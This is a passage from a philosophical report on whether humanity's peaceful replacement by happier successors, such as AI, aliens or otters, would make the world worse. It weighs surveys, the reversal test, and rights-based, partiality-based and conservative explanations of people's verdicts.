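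One solution is to change how we measure a group's welfare, so that extra lives add less and less once the group is large. Hong also considers accepting that the Few should sometimes come first, since compared with insects, we are the Few. *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* (2025) describes many species as having a much smaller range between their best and worst possible lives than we do. Our range might likewise be much smaller than the successors'. Under a theory that always favoured the happiest group, the successors would get everything, while under one that always favoured the least happy, insects might. Hong presents Group Prioritarianism as a reasonable middle ground, and says that "sacrifices must be made for the sake of human survival".

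### Is it still species-neutral?

Hong calls his theory welfarist because it counts only welfare. In the sense used here, a welfarist theory must also be species-neutral. If the six humans in the outcome with 940 successors were instead gloomy successors who still used 10 units each and had a welfare of 50, every life would be as good as before. But if the groups are species, the future population would contain one group instead of two, and its value would fall from 291.5 to √75,500, or about 274.8. Because the value depends on which species has the welfare, the theory is neither species-neutral nor welfarist in this sense.

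Hong could reply that the relevant groups are defined by how efficiently beings turn resources into welfare, not by species. The gloomy successors would then belong in the same group as the humans they replaced, and the value would stay at 291.5. This would make the theory species-neutral, but it would give us no reason to keep humans instead of gloomy machines.

Even if the groups are species, the theory isn't biased towards humans. If otters were in our position and faced happier successors, it would favour keeping some otters. But it does give weight to which species the welfare belongs to, and someone who thinks that only welfare matters will want to know why.

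## How far the verdicts can be trusted

Hong's theory starts from the verdict that humans should get some of the resources, so it can be no more reliable than that verdict. The arguments about otters, aliens and happier minds also depend on what people think when they imagine a case. Their verdicts may be evidence about what is valuable, but they may also come from a liking for whatever exists now, or from not believing what the case stipulates.

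### An experiment on extinction

Psychologists have studied extinction but hardly any have studied replacement. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) based an experiment on Parfit's comparison of peace and two nuclear wars. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They made the smaller catastrophe less deadly than Parfit's so that humanity could plausibly recover from it.

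Most people ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked them which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or the one between 80% dying and everyone dying. People who choose the gap between 80% and everyone find extinction "uniquely bad", in the researchers' phrase. Other participants answered the same questions about an altered version:

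- *Zebras*: the catastrophes kill 80% or 100% of the world's zebras, and no humans.
- *Sterilisation*: the catastrophes kill nobody, but leave 80% or 100% of people unable to have children.
- *Reminder*: the deaths are the same as in the original, but a note asks people to consider the long-term consequences and points out that humanity could recover from losing 80%.
- *Utopia*: if anyone survives, humanity goes on to a very long future without war, crime or sadness. If nobody does, all human knowledge and culture disappear too.

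The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people and the American sample had 855, but the figures in the last column come from only 28 British and 37 American respondents. The American increase for sterilisation, from 19% to 29%, was not statistically significant.

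Schubert and colleagues conclude that people judging human extinction concentrate on the victims and neglect the future. If three-quarters of people think mostly about the deaths in that case, they will probably do the same when they imagine aliens killing and replacing us. This is a good reason to distrust their verdicts about replacements that begin with a massacre.

It is harder to tell what people think would be lost. Unlike the reminder, the utopia version describes a wonderful future and adds that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Either difference might explain why the British figure rose from 50% to 77%. In principle, non-human successors could be just as happy and preserve that knowledge and culture, so anywhere from none to all of the 77% could care whether the survivors are human.

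The zebra version may be more revealing, because concern about unfinished science can't explain the answers. Even so, 44% of the British participants thought that losing the last fifth of the zebras was a bigger change for the worse than losing the first four-fifths. Some of them probably value the survival of a species for its own sake, though others may have been thinking about ecosystems or the lives of future zebras. Any who feel the same way about the survival of humans are not species-neutral. But the researchers didn't tell participants that equally contented antelopes would replace the zebras, so even this version doesn't compare a species with its successors.

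The figures also cover only people who gave the expected ranking (83% in the original British version), because the researchers asked nobody else about the two differences. The table therefore omits any pro-extinctionist who preferred everyone dying to a fifth of humanity surviving.

### What later surveys have asked

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked more directly whether extinction would be good, bad or neither. In their three surveys, conducted between 2022 and 2024, 66% to 70% of respondents called it bad.

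| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2022 (185 people) | 69% | 25% | 7% |
| China, 2023 (143 people) | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| US, 2024 (251 people) | 66% | 27% | 7% |

Most participants assumed that extinction would come through a catastrophe that caused great suffering and killed everyone. On average, they still tended to think extinction without suffering was bad, though less so. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who die. A painless handover would avoid the pain, and successors who carried on our work would save much of the progress. Whether a handover would satisfy the duty depends on whether future generations have to be human. Coleman and colleagues didn't ask about successors, so we can't tell how many participants would have changed their answer.

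No survey published in 2025 or 2026 seems to include a direct question about whether it would matter if good successors, such as AI, aliens or enhanced humans, took our place. The closest is probably FLI's *AI Principles* (2026), a February poll of 1,004 likely US voters. Given two statements, 80% preferred the one that began "AI should serve people, not replace them" and 10% preferred the other. But the first statement also called for privacy, protection of children and corporate accountability, and the second opposed heavy regulation, so respondents could have picked the first because they wanted stricter rules for chatbots or didn't want AI to take their jobs.

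Other polls ask about danger:

- In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), 69% of 1,509 US adults were at least somewhat concerned about that prospect.
- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct.
- In September, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

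One can fear being wiped out without having any view about whether the machines' lives would be worth as much as ours.

Research on unusual minds has mostly addressed other questions. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports expert forecasts of whether and when digital minds will exist, and *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports what AI researchers and the public believe about whether AI has experiences. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, people who felt more strongly that their lives mattered were less likely to approve of uploading a mind to a computer. But uploading happens to a person, and someone can dislike it without minding who lives on Earth in 500 years.

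### If another species were here now

Even if surveys showed that most people would refuse a handover, those people might be biased. The forum post *[Thought Experiment] If Human Extinction “Improves the World,” Should We Oppose It?* suggests that the wish for humanity to survive may be a bias in favour of our own species. It proposes that we choose between worlds without knowing whether we will be born as a human or an AI, and assumes we would pick the world with the most total happiness. That is doubtful, because someone who is certain to be born would do better to pick the world with the highest average happiness. This method also hides our attachments along with our species, so it can show what we would choose without those attachments, but not whether they are mistakes.

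People may also prefer humans simply because humans are already here, which would be status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) illustrates this bias with a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with the reliable supply chose to keep it, and about 58% of the others chose to keep theirs. Fewer than 6% in either group wanted what the other group had. It is very unlikely that so many households already happened to have the plan that suited them.

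Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect this bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall, and that reducing it would too, they should explain why the present amount can't be improved on. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. For example, people who think it would be bad to make everyone more intelligent rarely want to make everyone less intelligent. It would be surprising if human intelligence happened to be at a level where a small change in either direction made things worse.

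We can try something similar with replacement. Suppose otters have cities and humans have never existed. The otters could freely and painlessly hand over their planet to humans, who would be slightly happier there. Would we want them to? We can then compare our answer with the one we give for our own world, if humans could hand it over to slightly happier otters in the same way.

| Otters live here, and humans would be happier | Humans live here, and otters would be happier | What the answers favour |
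|---|---|---|
| Replace the otters | Keep the humans | Humans |
| Keep the otters | Keep the humans | Whoever is here already |
| Replace the otters | Replace the humans | Whoever would be happier |
| Keep the otters | Replace the humans | Otters |

The test works only if the newcomers are happier, because otherwise even someone who favors no species would have no reason to want either replacement.

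Many people would probably keep the otters and also keep the humans. Bias towards humans can't be the whole explanation, because keeping the otters means turning down a planet full of humans. But these people seem to favour the status quo, and we can ask them why.

Bostrom and Ord's test applies to quantities that can go up or down by degrees, and species is not a quantity, so this isn't quite their test. The human share of the beings who run cities on Earth is a quantity, but it is already 100%, so we can't ask about raising it. It also isn't suspicious for the best value to lie at the end of a scale, since the best share of children with enough to eat is 100% too.

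Another difference is that the electricity customers all chose among the same six plans. A history in which otters give way to humans differs from one in which humans have been here all along, so someone who rejects both replacements isn't ranking the same two histories in opposite ways. Their answers are consistent, but they still need a reason to favor the existing species.

### Reasons to keep whoever is here

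Bostrom and Ord consider four ways of meeting the demand for a reason, and think none of them succeeds as an objection to making people cleverer. Some of them are stronger objections to replacing humans.

*Adaptation.* Evolution may have adapted a creature so well to its surroundings that any change would be for the worse. This might explain why our hearts are the right size for our bodies, but evolution selects for leaving descendants, not for happiness. In any case, the example stipulates that the newcomers would be happier.

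*Harm during the transition.* The United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better, because switching is expensive. A handover would also do harm, such as making the last generation lonely. But this harm would be temporary, while the benefits could last. Suppose the last three human generations each lose 10% of their welfare, and every generation of successors is 1% better off than humans would have been. The gains would make up for the losses after 30 generations, or roughly 900 years. So the harm is a good reason to reject a small or brief improvement, but not a large and lasting one.

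One risk is that the newcomers might turn out worse than expected. Bostrom and Ord reply that changes can also turn out better than expected. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are, and unable to foresee literature or music. We are the ones who enjoy the literature, so we should be as wary of our hindsight here as in the case of the Neanderthals. But replacement is especially risky because it is hard to undo. If humans wait a century, they can still hand over, but if they hand over now and regret it, nobody may be left to change course. That is a strong practical reason for caution, and otters would have it too, but it doesn't show that a handover certain to go well would make the world worse.

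Perhaps we have a duty to benefit only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. Then neither we nor the otters would have a duty to create happier successors. This explains why someone might reject both replacements. It supports the verdict that we needn't hand over to successors, but doesn't show that their world would be worse.

The test doesn't cover two other reasons. The existing species may be entitled to its home, as the Smiths are to their house by the sea, but Bostrom and Ord set such entitlements aside because they ask only about consequences. People may also be attached to what they have. In an experiment Bostrom and Ord describe, students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90% declined to swap. The students may have grown fond of their mugs, which needn't be irrational. But Bostrom and Ord insist that someone judging consequences must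 do more than report what she likes. Whether attachment can justify keeping what already exists, rather than just being a liking, depends on principles like Cohen's.

### Reversing the change twice

Bostrom and Ord also propose a stronger test. A poison gets into the water supply and will make everyone slightly less intelligent. To offset it, people take a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than they were before the poison. Nobody would want to put more poison in the water to prevent this. They argue that it would therefore have been good to take the therapy even if there had never been any poison, since the result is the same.

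In a similar story about replacement, a virus makes almost everyone infertile, and the last large generation of humans raises artificial children to keep the cities going. Two centuries later, eight billion artificial people live there and are slightly happier than humans would have been. The virus dies out, and a few fertile humans on a remote island could repopulate the planet. Should the artificial people stop having children to make room for them?

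Many of us would say no. If the cases are parallel, it would have been good to hand over to artificial people even without the virus. But the parallel is weakened because a handover without the virus requires people to give up a flourishing human population, whereas taking the therapy without the poison doesn't require anyone to give up something they value. Someone who thinks existing societies should continue can favour keeping the humans before the virus and the artificial people after it. So the double test again shows that people may favour whoever is already here, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to.

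### When people don't believe the case

We learn little about a case from someone's verdict if they have a different case in mind. In an online experiment, researchers asked about 400 Americans to imagine computer simulations that reproduced human bodies and brains in exact detail. They told participants that these digital humans would have exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans. Participants then rated that capacity from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the same as a typical human. The average rating was 54 for digital humans and 87 for chimpanzees.

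Participants rated how bad it would be to harm a digital human, on a scale where 100 meant as bad as harming a typical human. The average was 44, compared with 84 for a chimpanzee. Disbelief seems to explain much of the low rating. In the researchers' analysis, a suffering rating ten points higher went with a harm rating about 6.5 points higher. If that pattern held up to the top of the scale, people who fully accepted the description would have rated the harm at about 75. On this crude estimate, disbelief accounts for slightly more than half of the gap between 44 and 100. The rest could come from prejudice against digital beings, partiality, or loose use of the scale.

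These beliefs were also easy to change. After a short conversation in which the AI model GPT-4o defended the moral status of digital humans, average ratings rose to 64 for suffering and 57 for harm. Some participants may only have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

If people react the same way to Shiller's successors, many of those who refuse a handover are refusing something he didn't propose. Suppose a woman doesn't care which species lives on Earth, but thinks there is a 40% chance that the successors would feel nothing and that their lives would then be worthless. She should refuse unless the successors, if conscious, would have lives at least two-thirds better than human lives. An observer who assumed she believed the description would wrongly conclude that she refused out of loyalty to humanity.

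People may find it just as hard to believe that the successors are kind. Someone who already thinks AI is likely to drive humanity extinct won't set that belief aside because a questionnaire describes a gentle machine. Such distrust would be sensible in real life, since anybody who wanted us to accept dangerous successors would also describe them as gentle. But the respondent would then be judging the machines she expects rather than the ones in the question.

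We can allow for people's doubts about whether machines can feel. One way is to use biological successors, since hardly anyone doubts that an otter feels pain. People who would accept happier otters but not happier machines are probably not defending human survival as such. Another way is to compare exact digital simulations of humans with equally happy digital minds that have nothing to do with us. Any doubt about whether computers can feel should then count roughly equally against both.

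A survey could combine these methods with the two disasters from the discussion of the alien fleet. All participants would read that people on Earth stop having children and the last of them dies peacefully in 2300. Each group would then read a different ending, in which nobody comes afterwards, happy aliens settle, happy machines settle, or happy humans return from a distant colony. Participants would rate the outcome and say how far they believed that the newcomers were conscious, happy and kind. If even those who fully believed this rated the aliens well below the returning humans, that would be good evidence that they care about human survival as well as the continuation of value, though not that they are right to do so.

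## Which principles fit all the verdicts

Even a well-designed survey would give us only a list of verdicts, and we would still need a principle that accounts for them. The table lists six cases, each with a guess at what most people's verdict would be.

| Case | Common verdict | Killing? | Force? | Does an existing people make way? | Are the successors its descendants? | Shared values? | Who is judging? |
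|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Never-humans*: otters build cities instead | Nothing to regret | No | No | No | No | Yes | A human, who would not have existed |
| *Neanderthals* | A pity, but no disaster | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Partly | Unknown | A descendant of the winners |
| *Managing aliens* decide to remove us | We may resist | Williams doesn't say | Probably | Yes | No | Some | Someone on the losing side |
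| *Hostile fleet* | We may resist | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Some | Someone on the losing side |
| *Empty planet resettled* after a natural virus | Better than if nobody came | No | No | No, it has already died out | No | Unknown | An onlooker |
| *Painless handover* | Divided, with many reluctant | No | No | Yes, but no individual has to | Not biologically | Yes, by design | A member of the species that steps aside |

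In both alien cases, the successors probably use force, they aren't our descendants, and the person judging is on the losing side. Any of these could explain why we would resist. The handover is the only case in which humanity ends without force or early deaths, so it is the most useful for telling these explanations apart, but it is also the case people disagree about most.

### Resisting the aliens and accepting the otters

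Siding with humanity against the aliens doesn't refute species-neutrality, because people can be loyal to their own side without thinking its victory would be the better outcome. The verdict would count against species-neutrality only if we still ranked the aliens' future lower after setting aside the killing and coercion.

Our calm about the otters doesn't prove species-neutrality either. As with the couple whose daughter emigrates, it may not have mattered who came along in the first place, but losing those who did could still matter.

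### Five explanations

- *Rights*: species makes no difference to the value of an outcome, but people have rights against being killed or coerced.
- *Partiality*: species makes no difference to the value of an outcome, but people may favour their own kind.
- *Conservatism*: people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with better ones.
- *Human value*: the existence of humans makes an outcome better, over and above anybody's welfare, knowledge or art.
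- *Bias*: species makes no difference to value, and the verdicts that favour humans are mistakes.

| Case | Rights | Partiality | Conservatism | Human value | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-humans | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fails | Accepts the verdict |
| Neanderthals | Fits | Fits | Partly fits | Fits | Accepts the verdict |
| Managing aliens | Partly fits | Fits | Fits | Partly fits | Dismisses it |
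| Hostile fleet | Fits | Partly fits | Partly fits | Partly fits | Dismisses it |
| Empty planet resettled | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Accepts the verdict |
| Painless handover | Fails | Partly fits | Fits | Fits | Dismisses the reluctance |

### Rights and partiality

A view that combines species-neutral value with rights implies that the otters' world is as good as ours, that the settlers on the empty planet are welcome, and that the fleet has no right to come. It also lets us condemn any violence against the Neanderthals while thinking that their replacement did not make history worse.

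The managing aliens are a harder case, because whether they violate anyone's rights depends on how they would remove us. Suppose they use no force, but argue so well and provide such pleasant retirement homes that each human generation freely has fewer children than the last. This violates nobody's rights, but Williams's resisters would presumably still object.

The handover is the hardest case for the rights explanation. If everyone consents and the successors are slightly happier, the outcome is better and nobody has a complaint, so a defender has to explain why so many people are reluctant. These people may doubt that the successors feel anything, or suspect that some humans would be pressured into agreeing. They may also feel a regret that is fitting but isn't a judgment about which outcome is better. If they still ranked the handover lower after their doubts were settled and the regret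 was set aside, the defender would have to say that they were wrong.

Partiality better fits the verdict on the resisters and their posters, since loyalty doesn't depend on the aliens' method. It also predicts that verdicts will vary with the judge's standpoint. For example, a Neanderthal would have sided with the Neanderthals, while we are glad our ancestors won.

Partiality alone doesn't explain our verdict on the hostile fleet, even though we would certainly be partial to the people it attacks. A bystander with no ties to either side would also condemn the fleet, and we would object almost as strongly if its crew were human. A defender of partiality therefore has to add rights against killing, which is easy because the two explanations are compatible. Together they fit nearly all the verdicts in the table.

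But the combination has trouble with the reversed handover, in which otters could choose to give way to slightly happier humans. Someone partial to humans should support this. People who would rather keep the otters are favouring whoever is already there, which fits conservatism.

### Cohen's conservatism

G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, argues for "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. He doesn't object to new things as long as they don't require destroying valuable old ones.

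He gives three grounds for the bias. The first is that we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value in it. In *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013), Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu illustrate this with a story about Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose the statue consists of a unique material, and Michelangelo could break it up and use the material to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. Cohen would tell him not to. The argument goes roughly like this:

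1. *David* is valuable in itself, and not merely as a means to something else.
2. Anyone who would happily destroy it for a slightly better statue is treating it as a mere container for beauty.
3. This is a way of treating it as a means, so it is a mistake about the kind of value *David* has.

The second ground is personal value. A woman may keep her wedding dress although she could buy a finer one, because she was married in it. The third, which Cohen discusses more briefly, is that we should accept some things as given and not try to shape or control everything.

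Cohen applied the first two ideas to human beings. He thought we have reason to preserve humans because they have a certain kind of value, and a further reason because "they are us". He would have hesitated to use genetic engineering even to eliminate envy, partly because our bad traits are part of what makes us the particular creatures we cherish. He also thought it "ghastly" to imagine a man gradually replacing his own flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. So he would probably have disliked successors who were transformed versions of us as well as those built from scratch.

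Conservatism explains why people might accept the otters but resist a handover. If humans had never existed, there would have been nothing human to preserve. Pugh and colleagues point out that conservatives don't have to claim that evolution produced something special in us. If we had been very different, that nature would have been worth keeping instead. Conservatives can also accept the settlers on the empty planet, because they destroy nothing.

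This differs from a preference for humans. Suppose a human future contains 1,000 units of welfare, and the conservative gives an extra 100 units of weight to whichever species is already here. She keeps humans unless the successors' future contains more than 1,100 units. If otters were here instead, she would give them the same extra 100 units. If she counts this weight as part of the outcome's value, she isn't species-neutral in this report's sense, because she thinks the world gets worse when an equally happy species replaces the existing one. But she doesn't think any species is worth more than any other, so someone can reject species-neutrality without believing that humans are superior.

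If she thinks the weight affects only what people have reason to do, she can remain species-neutral about value. Hong reads conservatives this way, as giving broadly non-consequentialist reasons against replacement, that is, reasons that don't depend only on how good the results are.

The weight of 100 units is made up, and Cohen gives no figure. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him telling readers not to expect one. Cohen said that justice always comes before the conservative bias, and he accepted that a large enough gain in value could justify a replacement, though we should still lament the loss. This is sensible, but without a figure the view is hard to test. One conservative could refuse a handover that doubled everybody's welfare while another accepted one that raised it by a tenth.

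### Is humanity a thing that we can preserve?

Pugh and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. Many particular humans exist now, but future humans don't, so a painless handover destroys nobody who exists. Conservatism seems to tell us only to look after the people already here, and Pugh and colleagues suggest that it might even favour extending those people's lives over creating new generations.

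A conservative who objects to a handover therefore has to treat humanity as a single thing that outlasts its members. Cohen's favourite example, the Oxford college All Souls, suggests how. The college, where he was a fellow, has outlived its early fellows by centuries. He wanted it to remain *what* it is, though not exactly *as* it is. Pugh and colleagues say that it stayed the same college when the fellows replaced quills with typewriters and then computers, but that turning the chapel into a gym would threaten its identity. They call a change "organic" if it doesn't break our sense of sharing a history with the thing. A slow change isn't necessarily organic. A glass tower in the middle of the old quad would be out of place even if it took 50 years to build.

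If humanity is like the college, the conservative verdict depends on the kind of handover. A few artificial children in each generation, raised in human families and taught human songs, might be like the computers, while a whole generation of strangers with no interest in us would be like the gym. Conservatism would then protect the continuity of human life more than the species *Homo sapiens*, although someone who shared Cohen's horror at the artificial man would want to keep human bodies too.

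A thing's history may also matter more than its mere existence. In another version of the story, Michelangelo has enough material left to make *Eve* without touching *David*. As soon as he finishes *Eve*, he thinks of something better and wants to break *Eve* up. Pugh and colleagues find this much less objectionable than destroying *David*, because people have admired *David* for centuries, whereas *Eve* has no history yet. For species, this suggests that we should be more reluctant to let humanity end than to stop making a kind of mind that engineers invented last year, even if both live equally well.

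If history is what counts, we may not need conservatism. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that people who want to produce the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as valuable in itself. They could then rank the end of humanity as a loss without being troubled by the otters, who would have had a history of their own. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) agrees that Cohen's cases don't favour conservatism over more ordinary theories of value, but argues that a different case, "Mirrored Histories", does.

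The Neanderthals are the hardest case for a conservative. They were valuable, they existed, and another people took their place. A conservative can consistently want to preserve both them and us, because her reasons depend on the time. Forty thousand years ago there was reason to preserve the Neanderthals, and now there is reason to preserve the people who replaced them. But she has to say that anyone who could have kept the Neanderthals going had a reason to do so, even if it would have somewhat harmed the civilisation that came later. Few of the people who feel sorry that the Neanderthals died out would go that far.

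### Two other kinds of conservatism

In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) agrees with Cohen that people are not containers for value, but doubts that this is enough to support Cohen's conclusion. Suppose you own a dress that you value because it belonged to Princess Diana. You lose it while acquiring another of her dresses, which is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. If you are content with the second dress, you don't seem to have treated the first as a mere container for value.

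Cohen's principle also gives us reason to preserve too much. A pleasant sensation is valuable in itself, but nobody has reason to keep one when a better one is available, and we have no reason to make a sandcastle last for ever. The principle also gives us no reason to recover what we have lost. If we had a forged second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* and could exchange it for the real one, Nebel thinks we should, but Cohen's principle gives us a reason only to keep the forgery, because that is the one that exists. If successors had replaced us and later had the chance to bring humans back, the principle would give them a reason to preserve themselves but no reason to restore us.

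Samuel Scheffler bases conservatism on our attitudes instead. As Nebel explains his view, to value something is partly to see yourself as having reasons to look after it, and if the thing is worth valuing, you do have those reasons. Valuing also requires attachment, and you can't be attached to something you have never encountered. So we can value humanity but not successors who don't yet exist, however lovable they would be. Scheffler can thus explain the bias towards what already exists without claiming that mere existence is important.

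The drawback is that the reasons disappear if people stop caring. Nebel objects that we have reason to preserve an untouched wilderness on a distant planet even if nobody has ever seen or valued it. Scheffler has a partial answer, limited to humanity. According to Fanciullo, Scheffler thinks the value of humanity itself also gives us "attachment-independent" reasons to keep the chain of human generations going.

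Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) also starts from attachment, but emphasises that losing what we are attached to is painful. This makes conservatism less mysterious, but also a much weaker defence of humanity. A welfarist can already count the pain, and if it were our only reason to resist a handover, we would have to weigh it against the welfare of all later generations, and no one would be left to feel the loss after the last human died.

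Nebel's own proposal is that we have reason to preserve a thing when it is worth caring about for its own sake and its preservation would be good *for it*. Applied to humanity, which is not one of his examples, the argument would be:

1. Humanity is worth caring about for its own sake.
2. It would be bad for humanity to end.
3. It is never better for something to come into existence than never to exist.
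4. So we have a reason of this kind to preserve humanity, but no matching reason to create successors.

The argument also explains why the otters' world needn't trouble us, because never existing isn't bad for humanity. Unlike Scheffler's view, it gives the same reason to everyone, including aliens who feel nothing for us.

Premise 2 is the doubtful one. Nebel is willing to say that a friendship's ending is bad for the friendship, or that bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for the ecosystem, but he doesn't insist on this. Some people think that only beings with feelings can be better or worse off. On that view, Nebel's principle protects each living human but not humanity, and a painless handover is bad for no living human.

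Even if humanity has a good of its own, lasting forever might not be good for it. Nebel says that it can be bad to cut a conversation short, but that we have no reason to prolong one past its proper end. If human culture is a conversation, as Levy described it, we would need to know whether it has a natural end, and whether a handover would interrupt it or let others join in.

### If human existence adds value

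The simplest objection to a handover is that an outcome is better if humans are in it. Suppose the existence of humans is worth 100 units on top of everybody's welfare. A human future with 1,000 units of welfare is then worth 1,100, so it is better than a successors' future worth 1,050.

But the same 100 units also count against the otters. If they live exactly as well as we do, their world is worse than ours by 100 units, and it would have been a pity if they had evolved instead. The result is even stranger if otters already run the planet. Suppose their future contains 1,000 units of welfare, and a human future would contain only 950. Adding the 100 units brings the human future to 1,050, so it would be better for the otters to hand over to humans who would be less happy than they are. A defender has to accept this and say that an otter who disagreed would be mistaken about her own importance.

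She could avoid this by saying that any intelligent species adds value of its own. Then the otters' world is as good as ours, but so is the successors' world, and equally happy successors make up for the loss of humanity. The explanation can fit our calm about the otters or our reluctance about the handover, but it can't easily fit both.

The two explanations also differ when no humans are left to preserve. Suppose aliens find a lifeless Earth and a record of human DNA. They could use the record to grow a human population, or they could create a new species that would be equally happy. If human existence adds value, they should grow humans. Cohen's principle gives them no reason to prefer either option.

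One argument for the extra value depends on past sacrifices. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, as Fanciullo describes them, think that letting humanity die out would wrong people who made great sacrifices for future generations, because those sacrifices would no longer be worthwhile. This treats the otters and the handover differently, since no humans made sacrifices in a world without humans. But whether a handover wrongs these people depends on whom their sacrifices were for. A soldier who died so that his people would survive might have a complaint if machines replaced them, but an engineer who built a sea wall for whoever came to live behind it has none.

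*How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, an essay by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, claims that humanness is morally important "above and beyond, say, happiness". Hoel's example is *Brave New World*, where drugs keep people happy but they have no real human relationships. The people in the novel are human, so what they lack can't be membership of our species. He also proposes the Shakespeare Test, which asks whether a future civilisation still resembles something in Shakespeare's work and can appreciate it. Machines that fall in love, envy their brothers and quarrel with their fathers might pass, while humans who had lost interest in all this would fail. These examples support the view that a good future takes more than happiness, and someone who is neutral between species can accept that view.

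Hoel also argues that we can't make moral judgments about inhuman futures, because our ethical ideas don't apply to them. If that is true, we can't say that such futures would be better or worse than ours.

### If the verdicts are bias

A defender of the bias explanation can accept our verdicts about the otters, the Neanderthals and the settlers, and dismiss the ones that favour humans. But she has to say which bias explains the verdicts she dismisses. If we were biased towards our own species, we should regret the otters' world, and most of us apparently don't. A bias towards whatever exists now should also make us prefer our actual history to theirs. She might reply that people mind losing something much more than never having had it, and that nobody loses anything in the otters' world.

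That reply describes almost exactly the pattern of verdicts a conservative would expect. The conservative thinks the pattern is reasonable and her opponent thinks it is a mistake, so more verdicts of the same kind won't settle the dispute. Pugh and colleagues admit that Cohen's view looks suspiciously like status quo bias, and they aren't fully persuaded by his answer. They think the worry is more serious for keeping things just because they exist and are valuable than for keeping things because we have a special relationship with them. This seems right, because the reversal test doesn't show that a shared history is an arbitrary reason for keeping something.

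The bias explanation is least believable in the fleet case. A defender who dismisses our resistance entirely would have to say that the bystander who condemns mass murder is biased too. Some utilitarians may accept that if the aliens are happy enough. Most people would rather admit that killing everyone is wrong, but then the bias explanation becomes the rights explanation plus a claim about handovers.

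### A handover that everyone freely accepts

A case with as few complications in the handover as possible best separates the explanations. Suppose that in 2100 every human being, well informed and under no pressure, decides to have no human children. Their successors are certain to be conscious and will live exactly as well as humans would have. The last human dies contentedly in 2210. Is this worse than if people had freely decided to keep having human children?

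The welfare is equal so that a gain for the successors can't hide a loss. The table gives two versions because the answer may also depend on how the people feel about humanity.

| Explanation | They still love humanity | They no longer care about it |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | No objection | No objection |
| Partiality | A reason to carry on, which they may set aside | No reason to carry on |
| Cohen's conservatism | A reason to carry on | Still a reason, though a weaker one |
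| Scheffler's attachment-based conservatism | A reason to carry on | No reason to carry on |
| Nebel's conservatism | A reason, if ending is bad for humanity | The same reason |
| Human value | The outcome is worse | The outcome is worse |
| Bias | Their reluctance would be a mistake | No reluctance to explain |

The version in which nobody cares is more revealing. It resembles a village where everyone has lost interest in the medieval church. The villagers own it and unanimously agree to replace it with a new one that is just as beautiful. They violate nobody's rights and ignore nobody's attachment, but many visitors would still think they had destroyed something they had reason to keep. If we think the same about the last humans, then neither rights nor partiality can be the whole explanation. If we think the last humans have lost nothing, then our objection to other handovers was probably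 about consent or attachment.

The church isn't a perfect parallel, because the villagers' grandchildren might have come to love it. To rule out a similar loss for the successors, we can add that they never wish they had known us. Some people might then no longer feel a sense of loss. If so, that feeling depended on somebody minding, rather than on the value of humanity itself.

Anyone who still feels a loss when a contented generation unanimously chooses not to have human children has to say that this generation had a reason to have them. This sounds intrusive, but a reason is weaker than a duty, and their own wish not to have children may easily outweigh it, just as a couple may leave a family farm without an heir. So a conservative can allow the handover and still say that the people who chose it gave up something worth keeping. Someone who accepts only rights and species-neutral value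 can share the conservative's sadness, but can't say that the choice made the world worse.
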